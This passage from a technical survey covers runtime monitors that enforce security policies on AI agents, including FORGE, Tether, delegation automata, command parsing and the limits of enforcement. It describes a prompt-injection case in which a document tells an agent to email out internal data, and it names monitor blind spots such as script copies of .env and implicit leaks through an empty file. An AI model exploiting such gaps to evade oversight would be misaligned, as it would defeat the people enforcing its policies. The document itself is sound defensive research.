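Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, present a monitor called FORGE, which an earlier version of the paper called PCAS. It records events in a graph, with an edge from one event to another if the first may have influenced the second. Its rules are in Datalog, a language for database queries in which a rule can refer to its own results. For R8, three rules are enough:

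- HasSecret(e) if SensitiveInput(e).
- HasSecret(e) if DependsOn(e, e′) and HasSecret(e′).
- Deny(a) if ExternalSend(a) and HasSecret(a).

The second rule is recursive. An event has secret data if it depends on another event that has secret data, so the label can pass through any number of steps. FORGE applies the rules repeatedly until they produce no new facts. This always ends because a run has finitely many events, and each event can gain the fact HasSecret only once.

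Palumbo and colleagues use a somewhat weaker rule than R8. It blocks a message to an outsider only if the message depends on both secret data and untrusted text, which an attacker may have written. In their example, a user asks an agent to summarise a vendor's document that contains hidden instructions to send out internal data.

| Event | Depends on untrusted text | Depends on secret data |
|---|---|---|
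| The user asks for a summary | No | No |
| The agent calls the tool that reads files | No | No |
| The tool returns the vendor's document | Yes | No |
| The agent asks for an internal file | Yes | No |
| The tool returns the internal file | Yes | Yes |
| The agent tries to email an outside address | Yes | Yes |

FORGE blocks the email because both conditions hold. Only two of these events need an external label: the vendor's document is marked untrusted and the internal file is marked sensitive. The recursive rules derive the rest.

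A graph also helps when several agents work at once. Suppose one sub-agent reads .env while another, which has had no contact with the first, sends an email. A rule that forbids all emails after a confidential read would block this email because the read comes earlier in the trace. In the graph, no path leads from the read to the email, so FORGE allows it.

The same method can check whether an approval applies to a particular agent. Palumbo and colleagues tested this on a group of agents that look for links between drugs and health problems. Each agent needed a supervisor's approval in its own session before using a database of drug labels, and an approval for another session did not count. The agents made 40 unauthorised requests in 15 trials without FORGE and none with it, and they still answered correctly in all 15 trials with FORGE.

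The result depends on whether the graph contains the right edges. FORGE records messages, tool calls and tool results, but it doesn't follow what happens inside a shell command, so if a script copies .env, a later upload of the copy would appear harmless.

### Labels that spread with the data

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) attaches labels to the files themselves and handles hidden copies by observing what each command actually does. Its monitor first runs a command in a temporary copy of the file system, records its requests to the operating system, and holds back any network traffic. It then infers a list of simple actions, such as "read", "copy" and "upload", from this record. If the policy allows all of them, the monitor makes the changes permanent and releases the traffic. Otherwise it discards both.

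An information-flow label shows how sensitive some data is. Tether's labels are ordered, for example Public < Internal < Sensitive < Secret, and ⊔ means the higher of two labels. The monitor stores σ(f), the label of each file f, and T, the label of the agent's context, which is everything the model has seen so far. It also stores the agent's privilege level, which R8 doesn't need. The main transition rules, slightly simplified, are as follows.

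| Action | Change in the labels |
|---|---|
| The agent reads f | T becomes T ⊔ σ(f) |
| The agent writes to f | σ(f) becomes σ(f) ⊔ T |
| A command copies f to g | σ(g) becomes σ(f) |
| A command combines f₁ and f₂ into g | σ(g) becomes σ(f₁) ⊔ σ(f₂) |
| The agent deletes f | σ(f) returns to the lowest label |
| The agent uploads f | No change |

(For copied and combined files, the full rules also take into account a label on the destination folder, which is Public in the example below.)

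R8 then needs only one policy rule, which allows an upload of f only if σ(f) is Public. The table shows this rule applied to an example from the paper, with .env replacing the company inventory file. At the start, .env is Sensitive and everything else is Public.

| Step | Action | Label of tmp.csv | Label of report.txt | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Upload report.txt | Public | Public | Allow |
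| 2 | Copy .env to tmp.csv | Sensitive | Public | Allow |
| 3 | Copy tmp.csv to report.txt | Sensitive | Sensitive | Allow |
| 4 | Upload report.txt | Sensitive | Sensitive | Deny |
| 5 | Copy a public template to status.txt | Sensitive | Sensitive | Allow |
| 6 | Upload status.txt | Sensitive | Sensitive | Allow |

Steps 1 and 4 are the same command, so a stateless rule would have to treat them alike. Adding a hundred more copies between steps 2 and 3 would not change the result, because each copy passes the label on. Labels also handle the swapping example correctly, because copying a public file over a sensitive one changes the label back to Public.

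For each file, the monitor stores only the file's name and two bits, which are enough to distinguish four labels. As with the counters for R5, total storage grows with the number of files, not the length of the run. Sistla and colleagues contrast this with monitors that keep only a history of events, including AWS's Dogwood. These monitors don't label files, so a policy has to reconstruct the flow of data over a fixed number of copies and misses longer chains of copies.

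### Over-tainting

Labels can also spread to data that the secret never influenced, which is known as over-tainting. If a script reads .env to check that it exists and then writes the date to log.txt, Tether treats log.txt as a copy of .env. It detects the read and the write, but not where the written text came from.

No algorithm can determine for every program whether its output depends on a particular input. To be exact, a monitor would also have to check for noninterference, meaning that a different secret would have produced the same output, and it can't check that from a single run. A monitor that has to give an answer must therefore either miss some real flows or assume some that did not happen. Tether and FORGE are both designed to assume too many flows rather than miss real ones.

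The problem is worst when secret data enters the model's context. The model may use anything it has seen in any later output, and it can paraphrase the data so that comparing text would not detect it. FORGE therefore treats each message from the model as dependent on every earlier message in its history. In Tether, no transition rule lowers the context label T. If the agent in the example had displayed .env on the screen instead of copying it, T would have become Sensitive, and so would any file the agent wrote afterwards, even one that contained only "hello". The full policy in the paper also checks T before an upload, so it would have blocked the public status report in step 6.

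Sistla and colleagues measured how often such blocks occur on recorded runs of coding agents. Among runs in which Tether could trace every action, it stopped all 344 attacks but also interfered with 74 of 1,590 harmless runs (4.7%). Most of the 74 involved unrequested edits to protected files. Another 17 came from sensitive reads. A typical cause was "grep -r", which searches every file in a folder, including secret ones, so Tether treats the agent as having seen their contents. The rate may be higher in ordinary use, because the researchers refined their policy on runs from the same benchmarks until it no longer blocked too many harmless ones.

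Even a small false-alarm rate matters when attacks are rare. If one run in 1,000 is an attack and a monitor wrongly blocks 4.7% of the others, there are about 47 false alarms for each attack. A person who has to review all the blocked runs may soon start approving them without looking.

One way to reduce over-tainting is to keep secret data out of the model's context. Tether's rules encourage this, because copying a file from one place to another leaves T unchanged. Another way is declassification, in which a trusted person or program deliberately lowers a label, for example after checking that a summary contains no passwords. Tether doesn't currently include declassification, but Sistla and colleagues say it would be easy to add.

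A policy can also judge a call by where its important parts came from, instead of by everything in the context. In FORGE, Palumbo and colleagues compared the two approaches on AgentDojo, a set of tasks in which attackers hide instructions in the data an agent reads. The stricter policy used labels and blocked any call with real consequences once untrusted text had entered the context. The other checked whether the user had asked for the action and whether its target came from an acceptable source, so an agent could read a stranger's email and still pay a bill the user had mentioned.

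The agent in these tests used GPT-4o, an older model, and a standard defence that repeats the user's request after each batch of tool results.

| Policy | Harmless tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Standard defence only | 83.7% | 14.1% |
| With labels on the whole context | 33.2% | 0.6% |
| With checks on the source of each action | 62.5% | 0.9% |

Both policies stopped nearly all the attacks, but the one with labels kept the agent from completing more than half of the tasks it could otherwise do. Checking the source of each action recovered more than half of this loss, but it requires more work from the policy's author, who has to decide for each type of action which parts matter and which sources are acceptable.

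## Which rules need nesting?

Nesting can occur in an agent's trace or inside the argument of a single call. In the trace, one activity can start and finish inside another, as when a sub-agent starts its own sub-agent or a small database transaction runs within a larger one. Temporary permissions can nest in the same way. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes that in high-stakes settings, an agent should get access to a sensitive system only when it needs it, and only while the immediate task lasts. Inside an argument, a shell command can contain another command, an SQL query can contain a smaller query, and an object in JSON (a common format for structured data) can contain other objects. A gate receives the whole argument at once, so it can check the argument without any history, but it must work out the structure of the text.

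### Matching each finish with its start

A plain trace lists events in order but doesn't show which "finish" belongs to which "start". A nested word adds this information. Alur, Arenas and colleagues (2008), in *First-Order and Temporal Logics for Nested Words*, define it as a sequence of events with a matching relation μ, where μ(i, j) means that event i is a call and event j is the return that ends it. The terms come from ordinary programs, in which one procedure calls another and later gets control back. For agents, a call is the start of a sub-agent and a return is its finish. The relation has to meet three conditions:

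- Each call has at most one return, and each return has at most one call.
- A call comes before its return.
- Pairs do not cross. If μ(i, j) and μ(i′, j′) hold and i comes before i′, then the later call either ends before the earlier one does (j′ < j) or starts after it has ended (j < i′).

A visibly pushdown automaton is a machine for reading nested words. It has a finite set Q of states, a finite set Γ of stack symbols, and a transition function for each type of event:

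- Calls: Q × Σ_call → Q × Γ. The automaton changes state and pushes a symbol onto the stack.
- Returns: Q × Γ × Σ_return → Q. It pops the top symbol and uses it to choose the next state.
- Other events, such as tool calls: Q × Σ_other → Q. It changes state and leaves the stack alone.

In a visibly pushdown automaton, the type of event determines whether the automaton pushes or pops, whereas an ordinary stack machine may push on an event at one point in a run and pop on the same event at another. Two visibly pushdown automata that read the same trace therefore always push and pop together, so a single automaton can check both rules by storing pairs of symbols on its stack. Context-free rules in general don't combine this way. For example, one stack can check that there are as many approvals as requests, or that there are as many transfers as approvals. But the two rules together describe "n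 requests, then n approvals, then n transfers", which no machine with one stack can check. An approval has to pop in one rule and push in the other, and a visibly pushdown automaton can't treat the same event both ways.

### R9 with two levels of delegation

Under R9, a sub-agent may use only permissions that its caller held, and the caller gets its own permissions back when the sub-agent finishes. The automaton's state is the set of permissions of the agent currently running, and its stack holds the sets of the agents waiting for a result. In the table, the main agent may read, write and email. It starts sub-agent A, which starts sub-agent B.

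| | Event | Decision | Current set afterwards | Stack afterwards, top on the right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Main agent emails | Allow | read, write, email | Empty |
| 2 | Main agent starts A with read, write | Allow | read, write | {read, write, email} |
| 3 | A writes | Allow | read, write | {read, write, email} |
| 4 | A starts B with read | Allow | read | {read, write, email}, {read, write} |
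| 5 | B writes | Deny | read | {read, write, email}, {read, write} |
| 6 | B reads | Allow | read | {read, write, email}, {read, write} |
| 7 | B finishes | Allow | read, write | {read, write, email} |
| 8 | A writes | Allow | read, write | {read, write, email} |
| 9 | A starts C with read, email | Deny | read, write | {read, write, email} |
| 10 | A finishes | Allow | read, write, email | Empty |
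| 11 | Main agent emails | Allow | read, write, email | Empty |

The matching relation contains the pairs (4, 7) and (2, 10). Event 9 has no partner because the gate blocks it and C never starts.

If there is no limit on depth, R9 isn't finite-state. Suppose the main agent may email but starts a chain of n nested sub-agents, none of which may. Once all n sub-agents have finished, the main agent resumes and may email. If fewer have finished, a sub-agent without permission is still running. Each depth therefore forms its own group in the Myhill–Nerode test.

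R9 doesn't strictly need a stack, though. Permissions can only shrink from agent to sub-agent, so the agents that lack a given permission are always the most recent in the chain. For each permission, the gate can keep a counter of the agents in the current chain that lack it. When a sub-agent starts without the permission, the counter goes up by one. When a sub-agent finishes, the counter goes down by one unless it is already zero. The agent at work has the permission exactly when the counter is zero. In the table, the counter for email is 1 after event 2, 2 after event 4, 1 after event 7 and 0 after event 10.

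The gate needs the stack if a sub-agent can have permissions its caller lacks. For example, research sub-agents may browse the web but not edit files, while coding sub-agents may edit files but not browse. If either type may start the other, the gate has to remember their order, as in the first section, so counters are no longer enough.

### Looking back along the chain of callers

Rajeev Alur, Kousha Etessami and P. Madhusudan introduced CaRet, a temporal logic for nested words, in 2004. It is named after "call" and "return". In ordinary temporal logic, operators such as "once" and "since" move through the trace one event at a time, but in CaRet they can follow any of three types of path. The table traces each path back from event 8, in which A writes, and omits the blocked event 5.

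| Path | Events it visits | What it follows |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 7, 6, 4, 3, 2, 1 | Every earlier event |
| Abstract | 7, 4, 3 | A's own events, skipping what B did |
| Call | 2 | The starts of the agents still open at that point |

The call path is the natural one for R9. If "once_call p" means that p is true now or at some event on the call path, the rule for email is

always (email → ¬once_call (start without email)).

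Under this formula, an agent may email only if no open call in its chain withheld that permission. The main agent regains permission at event 11 without an extra clause to restore it, because A has finished and event 2 is no longer on the path. Such rules are called stack inspection, and Alur and colleagues list them among the properties that ordinary temporal logic can't express.

The abstract path suits rules about what one agent does itself. For example, a rule might require an agent that locks a database to unlock it before finishing. The abstract path counts only the agent's own "unlock", while the linear path would also count an "unlock" by any sub-agent.

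CaRet also appears unable to express the rule that every lock must be followed by an unlock before the procedure returns, where a procedure that it calls may do the unlocking. Alur and colleagues believe this but have no proof. Their own logic, NWTL, adds a path that takes the shortest route between two events and may jump from a call directly to its return. They prove that NWTL can express every property of nested words that first-order logic can express.

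### Tree-shaped rules in running software

The best-tested use of these automata for safety rules is in microservices, the small programs that together make up many large web applications. One request to such an application sets off a tree of further requests, much as one task for an agent can set off a tree of sub-agents. *SafeTree* (Grewal, Godfrey and Hsu, 2025) presents a language for rules about these trees and a compiler that turns each rule into a visibly pushdown automaton. Existing tools mostly check one pair of services at a time, such as whether A may call B.

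Their examples come from a hospital's system:

- The front end for European users must never reach the main database, however many services lie in between.
- When the payment service calls the database, the database must call only the event log.
- Every service that the testing service calls must lead to a payment, directly or through other services.
- The testing service must call the de-identification service, which removes personal details, and later the external lab.

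Such rules need careful wording. The paper's first formalisation of the fourth rule requires a call to the de-identification service and a later call to the lab. The sequence "lab, de-identify, lab" satisfies this, even though the first lab call may have sent the patient's name. A stricter variant in the paper avoids the problem by allowing only one call to the lab and requiring de-identification before it.

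No central monitor stores the stack. Each service already has a proxy, a small program that handles its network traffic, and the proxies run the automaton between them:

1. A request arrives with the automaton's current state in a header, which is a field attached to the message.
2. The proxy looks up the transition for this call. It stores the stack symbol in its own memory and writes the new state into the header.
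3. The service makes its own calls, and the proxies of the services it calls do the same.
4. When the service responds, its proxy combines the state in the header with the stored symbol and writes the next state into the response.

This works because each response pops the symbol that its own request pushed. It also requires each service to copy the header from incoming requests to the ones it sends, which many already do so that engineers can trace failures.

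The overhead was small. Grewal and colleagues tested 12 combinations of a rule and an application, using the hospital system and a hotel booking system. The automata had between 6 and 38 states, so the header needed at most six bits. The average delay per request was between 0.2 and 1.1 milliseconds. Running four copies of one rule at once raised the delay from 0.28 to 0.68 milliseconds. In artificial trees with 3 to 1,365 calls, the delay grew linearly, by about 0.08 milliseconds per call. These tests ran on a single computer under light load, but a language model usually takes far longer than these delays to choose its next action.

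The prototype logs a violation only after the whole tree has finished, so it doesn't block requests. Grewal and colleagues explain how it could block some earlier. The prototype's rules also can't refer to the arguments of a call, and they assume that a service waits for each response before continuing.

### Depth limits in coding agents

A limit on depth makes the rule finite-state, however many sub-agents run one after another. Suppose the main agent's permissions are fixed, each sub-agent has one of k permission sets, and there are at most d levels of sub-agents. The monitor has to record the set at each level in use, which takes

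1 + k + k² + … + k^d = (k^(d+1) − 1)/(k − 1)

states. Four sets and three levels make 85 states, or 7 bits. If there are ten separate permissions and a sub-agent can have any combination of them, k is 1,024, and three levels make about 1.07 billion states. That is still only 31 bits. R9 needs far fewer, because each permission is either still available or was lost at one particular level. With j levels in use, this leaves (j + 1)^10 possibilities, and adding these up for zero to three levels gives 1,108,650 states.

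Many agents do have such limits. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examined the source code of eleven coding agents and found that nine support sub-agents in some form. The table shows five of them.

| Agent | Depth of sub-agents | Tools a sub-agent gets |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Vibe | One level | Those of a profile marked for sub-agents |
| Hermes | One level by default, more if the user enables it | Only tools its parent has, minus six |
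| Codex | Harness tracks the depth | Inherited from the parent and filtered |
| OpenCode | One level by default, no limit if the user enables more | Set by permission rules, including its parent's prohibitions |
| Pi (with an extension) | No limit | Those listed in the sub-agent's own file |

According to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), nesting in Claude Code goes three layers deep. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes a research system that also defaults to three layers, in which every sub-agent is a complete harness that can start others.

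Ehrlich and Blackman (2026) describe in *LCM* how their coding agent, Volt, guards against endless delegation, in which each agent passes its whole task to the next and none does any work. Volt does this without a depth limit. A sub-agent that wants to start another must state which part of the work it is handing over and which part it will keep. If it can't name any work it will keep, the harness rejects the call. The main agent, read-only agents and tasks split into parallel parts are exempt.

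Ehrlich and Blackman argue that delegation must end because each level has less to do than the one above. They saw no runaway delegation in their tests. But the guard relies on the model's own description of the work, and a model could keep only something trivial for itself at every level. Even if delegation always ends, the guard sets no maximum depth in advance, so it doesn't make R9 finite-state.

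### Parent identifiers and shrinking permissions

A stack is useful when events don't show which agent they belong to. If each event includes its agent's identifier, and each start also includes the parent's, the gate can instead keep a table with one row per agent and look up the agent's row at every tool call. The caller's permissions stay in the caller's row while the sub-agent works, so the gate doesn't need to restore them afterwards. The gate can match a finish with its start by comparing their identifiers, as with refunds that include their payments' identifiers. OpenCode already stores the parent's identifier with each sub-agent's session.

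The gate also doesn't need to examine the whole chain if permissions shrink at every hop. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, represents an agent's scope as S = (R, A, D, X), where R is the set of resources it may use, A the types of action, D the classes of data, and X the pairs of actions that must not both occur in a session. Two scopes combine as

S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂).

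The agent at position i in the chain gets the scope S(pᵢ) = S(pᵢ₋₁) ⊓ S_role(pᵢ), where S_role is the scope for its role. For example, if the caller may read, write and email, and the tester role allows running programs and reading, a new sub-agent in that role may only read. Trusted software outside the model calculates this scope.

Each scope is then at least as narrow as the one before it, so by induction it is at least as narrow as all the earlier ones. It is therefore enough to check the scope once when a sub-agent starts, and then to check each tool call against that sub-agent's own scope. Muruaga extends the argument to budgets, proving that what an agent can reach never grows from one position in a chain to the next, provided that each agent inherits the amount its caller has already used. His implementation gave the expected result in all 99 test scenarios, which had chains of two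 to eight hops. These scenarios check the software against its specification and don't measure how real agents behave.

Developers often have to add such checks themselves. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) found in *Delegation Without Trust* that three popular toolkits for building agents, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, don't limit a sub-agent's authority by default. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools, has an authorisation scheme but doesn't narrow permissions at each hop. Dantuluri and Sundi work for a company that sells this kind of protection. Their finding doesn't apply to the eleven coding agents that Barbaste and colleagues studied, because none of those runs on a general-purpose toolkit.

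Even a harness with permission settings may not apply the narrower of the parent's and the sub-agent's. In Claude Code, some of the parent's permission modes override the sub-agent's own, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*. R9 still holds if the sub-agent ends up with exactly its parent's permissions, but a user who gave the sub-agent a stricter mode doesn't get the protection they intended. Delegation between different companies' agents is harder still, because the receiving system needs proof that permissions only shrank along the way. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists this as an open problem.

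### Rules that a check at each hop does not cover

Revocation is one example. Suppose the user cancels A's task while B is still working for A. B's permissions were narrower than A's when it started, so a check of B's permissions alone would let it continue. *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo et al., 2026) solves this with a table in which every grant of permissions has a parent identifier and a revoked bit. Revoking a grant also revokes everything below it, and the monitor allows an action only if every grant in the chain is still active. The monitor has to follow the parent links through any number of levels, much as FORGE's recursive rules follow data. A stack doesn't help, because it removes only the most recent entry, and the user may cancel a task in the middle of the chain.

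Limits on several agents together are another case. If the main agent has $3,000 left to spend and starts two sub-agents with that same limit, each stays within its caller's budget, but together they can spend $6,000. Muruaga's theorem compares positions along a single chain, so by itself it doesn't limit the total across branches, and the gate needs one counter shared by all the agents. Forbidden combinations, such as reading confidential data and then sending an email, also have to apply across the session, because one sub-agent may read the data and another send the email. Muruaga keeps a record of the whole session for this purpose and requires the gate to handle requests one at a time.

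Rules about what must happen somewhere below an agent, like the payment rule in the hospital system, need information to pass from sub-agents back up to their parents. With parent identifiers, a gate can keep one bit for each open agent and update the parent's bit whenever a sub-agent finishes.

### Parallel sub-agents

A single stack also works only if the agent that started last finishes first. Suppose the main agent starts A with read and write permission, then B with read-only permission. Both work at the same time, and A finishes first.

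| Event | Current set on a single stack | B's actual permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Main agent starts A with read, write | read, write | |
| Main agent starts B with read | read | read |
| A finishes | read, write | read |
| B writes | Allow | Should be denied |

The stack treats A's finish as B's and restores the wrong set. If only the starts and finishes are numbered, in order, the matching pairs are (1, 3) and (2, 4). These pairs cross, so the trace is not a nested word. The same gate would also have blocked A from writing while B was working.

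Such traces are common. In Claude Code, sub-agents work in the background by default, and up to twenty can run at once. SafeTree has the same problem with services that don't wait for a response, which Grewal and colleagues leave to future work. A table with one row per agent handles both examples correctly because the order in which agents finish doesn't matter.

Two agents may delegate to the same third agent, such as one that searches a company's files, and the structure is then no longer a tree. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a system called VERA, which represents delegation as a graph. If a user withdraws one agent's authority, the shared agent keeps its access as long as another valid path leads to it, so a monitor for this rule has to search the graph for such a path.

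Agents therefore need a stack only under a rare combination of conditions: there is no depth limit, events lack identifiers, sub-agents can gain permissions, and agents work one at a time. Older collections of rules don't suggest a great need for stacks either, since at most a quarter of the JavaMOP specifications used a context-free grammar. Nested words are still a clear way to define what a rule about delegation means, even if the gate that enforces it uses a table.

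### Commands inside commands

R1, which forbids pushing to the main branch, is easy to check if the agent has a dedicated push tool with a separate field for the branch name. Many coding agents instead push by running a shell command, which reaches the gate as a line of text. The push might be the whole command, one step in a longer command, or part of a command nested inside another.

The simplest check searches the text for a pattern, usually with a regular expression. But a search for "delete" matches both a command that deletes a file and a command that saves a note containing "delete this paragraph later". To tell them apart, a program has to identify where each quotation and each inner command begins and ends.

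With unlimited nesting, this needs more than a fixed number of states, for the same reason as "n opens, then n closes" in the first section. Suppose a database rule says that every query must limit its results to 100 rows. An SQL query can contain another query in brackets, which can contain a third. A pattern that searches for the limit may find it in an inner query, where it doesn't restrict the final result. To check the outer query, a program has to skip the inner one completely, however many levels it has. (Some pattern languages have extensions for nested text, but these go beyond regular expressions in the strict sense.)

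A parser solves this by turning the text into a tree, with each inner command or query as a branch. JSON is routinely parsed this way, which lets a gate read each field directly. Barbaste and colleagues found that OpenCode parses every shell command with a grammar for the shell's language. It also works out which files some commands refer to and asks the user about any outside the project. When a user chooses "always allow", OpenCode uses a dictionary of about 130 commands to decide how general the permission should be. For the version-control program git, it uses the first two words, so approving one "git commit" command covers later commits but not other uses of git. OpenHands, another coding agent, also checks parsed commands against rules for dangerous categories, such as downloading a program and immediately running it.

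Other tools work more directly on the command's text. Hermes converts some different ways of writing the same command to a common form, then compares the result with 47 dangerous patterns. Codex rules match the first words of a command, and each rule can include examples that it should or should not match. Codex tests these examples when it loads the rule, which catches some mistakes before the rule is in use.

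Parsing a command's text recovers its structure but can't reveal everything the command will do. If the command runs a script, the relevant steps are in another file, and if it contains a variable, the value may not exist until the command runs.

A tool can instead control or observe a command's effects. Codex also runs commands in a sandbox, a restricted environment that the operating system enforces. On Linux, the command can read files but can write only to approved folders, and Codex can cut it off from the network. These limits also apply to anything the command starts, so the depth of nesting doesn't matter. Tether, from the previous section, runs the command on a temporary copy of the files and then checks what the command did.

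A sandbox can be too coarse for some rules. Blocking the network prevents pushes to the main branch, but also all other pushes. The server that stores the code can enforce R1 more precisely, because each push it receives includes the branch name, whatever command or script produced it.

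## Which rules can no gate enforce by watching one run?

A gate with the right storage can enforce most of the rules discussed so far, but extra memory doesn't help with R10, R11 or a strict reading of R8. R10 concerns what will happen later, R11 depends on what a text means, and the strict R8 depends on what the agent would have done with a different secret.

### Holding a payment back until its confirmation

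R10 requires that every payment eventually receives a confirmation. It has no bad prefixes, so a monitor that can only allow a step or stop the run can't enforce it. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, studied a more powerful monitor called an edit automaton, which can also withhold actions and perform actions itself. It has a set Q of states and a transition function

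δ: Q × A → Q × (A ∪ {·}),

where A is the set of actions and "·" means no action. The automaton reads the next action that the program wants to take. If δ gives an action, the automaton performs that action and keeps the program's own one waiting. If δ gives "·", it discards the program's action. To allow an action, the automaton performs a copy of it and then discards the original. To stop the program, it discards everything from then on.

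For R10, the automaton holds back each payment while reporting success to the program. When the confirmation arrives, it performs everything it has held back, in the original order.

| Program's next action | What the automaton performs | Still held back |
|---|---|---|
| Log entry 1 | Log entry 1 | Nothing |
| Pay | Nothing | Pay |
| Log entry 2 | Nothing | Pay, log entry 2 |
| Confirm | Pay, log entry 2, confirm | Nothing |

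If the confirmation never arrives, the automaton performs only log entry 1, which satisfies R10.

Ligatti and colleagues prove that this method works for every renewal property, as long as the property permits the empty run and an algorithm can check finite runs against it. An infinite run complies with a renewal property if and only if infinitely many of its prefixes comply. All safety properties are renewal properties, and so is R10 if one confirmation can cover several payments.

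If each payment needs its own confirmation, R10 is no longer a renewal property. Suppose the run goes pay 1, pay 2, confirm 1, pay 3, confirm 2, and so on. Every payment is eventually confirmed, but at least one is always unconfirmed, so an automaton that waits until all payments so far are confirmed would never release anything. If the order of actions doesn't matter, the automaton could release each payment together with its own confirmation.

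The queue of held-back actions can also grow to any length. *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* (2021) cites a proof that edit automata with finitely many states can enforce only some regular properties.

A bigger problem is that many actions can't be delayed. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor can't pretend to send an email, wait for the reply, and then undo the email, because nobody replies to an email they haven't received. A bank confirms a payment only after receiving it, so an automaton that holds the payment back will wait forever for the confirmation. The method can work if the confirmation doesn't depend on the payment, such as a manager's signature.

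Khoury and Hallé therefore classify actions by what the monitor can do with them.

| Type of action | Can the monitor block it? | Can the monitor perform it? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controllable | Yes | Yes | Opening a file |
| Suppressible | Yes | No | Sending an email |
| Insertable | No | Yes | Adding a delay |
| Observable | No | No | A tick of the clock |

In their model, a monitor can hold back part of a run and release it later only if every action in that part is controllable. Some systems are designed to allow this. Card payments, for example, often reserve the money first and collect it later, so a gate could allow the reservation and hold back the collection. Tether's temporary copy of the files serves a similar purpose.

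### Why a gate cannot enforce "pay, then confirm"

By Ray's theorem from the first section, a gate that can't undo a call can exactly enforce only safety properties. "Exactly" means that the gate never lets a violation through and never changes a run that complies.

The proof that no gate can do this for R10 compares two runs:

- Run A: pay, confirm.
- Run B: pay, and then nothing more.

It has three steps:

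1. Run A complies, so the gate must allow the payment.
2. Run B begins with the same proposal after the same empty history, so the gate must allow that payment too.
3. In run B, no confirmation arrives and the gate can't take the payment back, so the run breaks R10.

A gate that blocked the payment would wrongly interfere with run A. Replacing it with a different action would also change run A, and replacing it with an equivalent payment would leave the problem in run B. Ray shows that making the gate's decisions random doesn't help either, because a gate that almost surely leaves compliant runs alone must almost surely allow the payment.

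The same argument applies to any rule that isn't a safety property. Such a rule forbids some infinite run even though every prefix of that run could still lead to a compliant one. The gate has to allow each step, so it allows the whole forbidden run.

Gates are therefore strictly weaker than edit automata, which can enforce every rule a gate can and also R10. But Ray notes that the two models make different assumptions. Edit automata are more powerful because they can delay actions and perform them later, which isn't possible for an irreversible call that has to run before anyone can respond to it.

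### What a deadline changes

If R10 instead required a confirmation within 24 hours, a payment followed by 24 hours without one would be a bad prefix, so the rule would be a safety property. A monitor could detect the violation by storing the time of each unconfirmed payment, but a gate still couldn't prevent it, as with the 60-second limit on waiting for a printer.

In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, Basin, Jugé and colleagues explain this by separating actions that a monitor can block from those it can only observe. They compare two rules:

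- After a failure, nobody may log in for three time units.
- After every request, a delivery must follow within three time units.

A gate can enforce a safety property only if every violation happens at an action the gate can block. For example, it can enforce a rule that a run breaks by logging in, because it can block the login. It can't enforce a time limit that a run breaks when the clock ticks, because it can only observe the tick.

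A gate can still limit the damage from a missed deadline, for example by blocking all new payments while any confirmation is overdue. If it can also perform actions itself, it could cancel any payment still unconfirmed after 23 hours. This would enforce the rule that every payment is confirmed or cancelled within 24 hours, provided that cancelling always works.

Another option is to restrict what the agent may do in the meantime. In an example from Schneider, once a customer has paid, the seller may do nothing except provide the service. This is a safety property, but the seller can comply by doing nothing. Likewise, a gate can stop an agent from starting other work until a confirmation arrives, but it can't make the confirmation arrive.

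### Rules that compare runs

Read strictly, R8 requires noninterference, meaning that the secret input (.env) has no influence on the public output (the network traffic).

Suppose .env contains one of two passwords, and two agents each read the file and then send a message.

| Password in .env | Message from agent A | Message from agent B |
|---|---|---|
| rose | "Ready at 9:00" | "Ready at 9:00" |
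| tulip | "Ready at 9:00" | "Ready at 10:00" |

Agent A's message reveals nothing about the password, but anyone who knows how agent B works can infer the password from the time. When the password is "rose", the two agents produce the same run. A monitor that sees only this run must give both agents the same verdict, so it will be wrong about one. Searching the messages for the password won't help either, because no message contains it.

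*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) introduced the term "hyperproperty" for rules of this kind. An ordinary rule is a set P of permitted runs, and a system whose possible runs form the set T satisfies it if T ⊆ P, so one can check each run separately. A hyperproperty is a set H of permitted sets of runs, and the system satisfies it if T ∈ H. Whether T belongs to H may depend on how the runs in T relate to one another.

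R12 also involves several sessions, but a monitor can join them into one trace because all the emails the rule counts were actually sent. R12 is therefore not a hyperproperty in the same way as noninterference, which also concerns runs that never took place.

Language models can respond differently to the same input, so the secret may not be the cause of a difference between two runs. *Logics for Context-free Hyperproperties* (Kuske, Winter and Zimmermann, 2026) gives a version of noninterference that allows for this. For any two possible runs π and π′, there must be a possible run with the public inputs and outputs of π and the secret inputs of π′. Agent B fails this test because it can't send "Ready at 9:00" when the password is "tulip". The test considers only which runs are possible, so agent B would pass if it sent the other time in one run out of a thousand, even though its messages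 would still usually reveal the password.

Blocking some runs can even cause a leak. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that randomly outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. Both 0 and 1 are possible outputs whatever the secret is. But if every run whose output differs from the secret is removed, the remaining outputs reveal the secret. A gate could have this effect if its decisions depended on secret data. With an ordinary rule, removing runs can never cause a violation.

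Monitors avoid comparing runs by enforcing a stricter rule, such as the ban on all network traffic after the agent reads .env. This ban blocks both agents' messages, although only agent B's need to be blocked. Tether and FORGE apply the same idea more precisely, using labels to block only data that the secret may have reached.

A monitor that labels only the files a command has changed can miss a leak. Suppose a script writes "x" to an empty public file, flag.txt, only if the password is "tulip", and the agent then uploads flag.txt. If the password is "rose", the script writes nothing, so the monitor leaves flag.txt public and allows the upload. The empty file reveals that the password isn't "tulip". To prevent this leak, the monitor would have to label every file the script could have changed, but it can't identify those files by watching one run.

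### Undecidable rules about text

R11 forbids emailing personal data to an unapproved recipient. For such a rule, there may be no algorithm that always gives the right answer, or there may be one but the judge in use makes mistakes.

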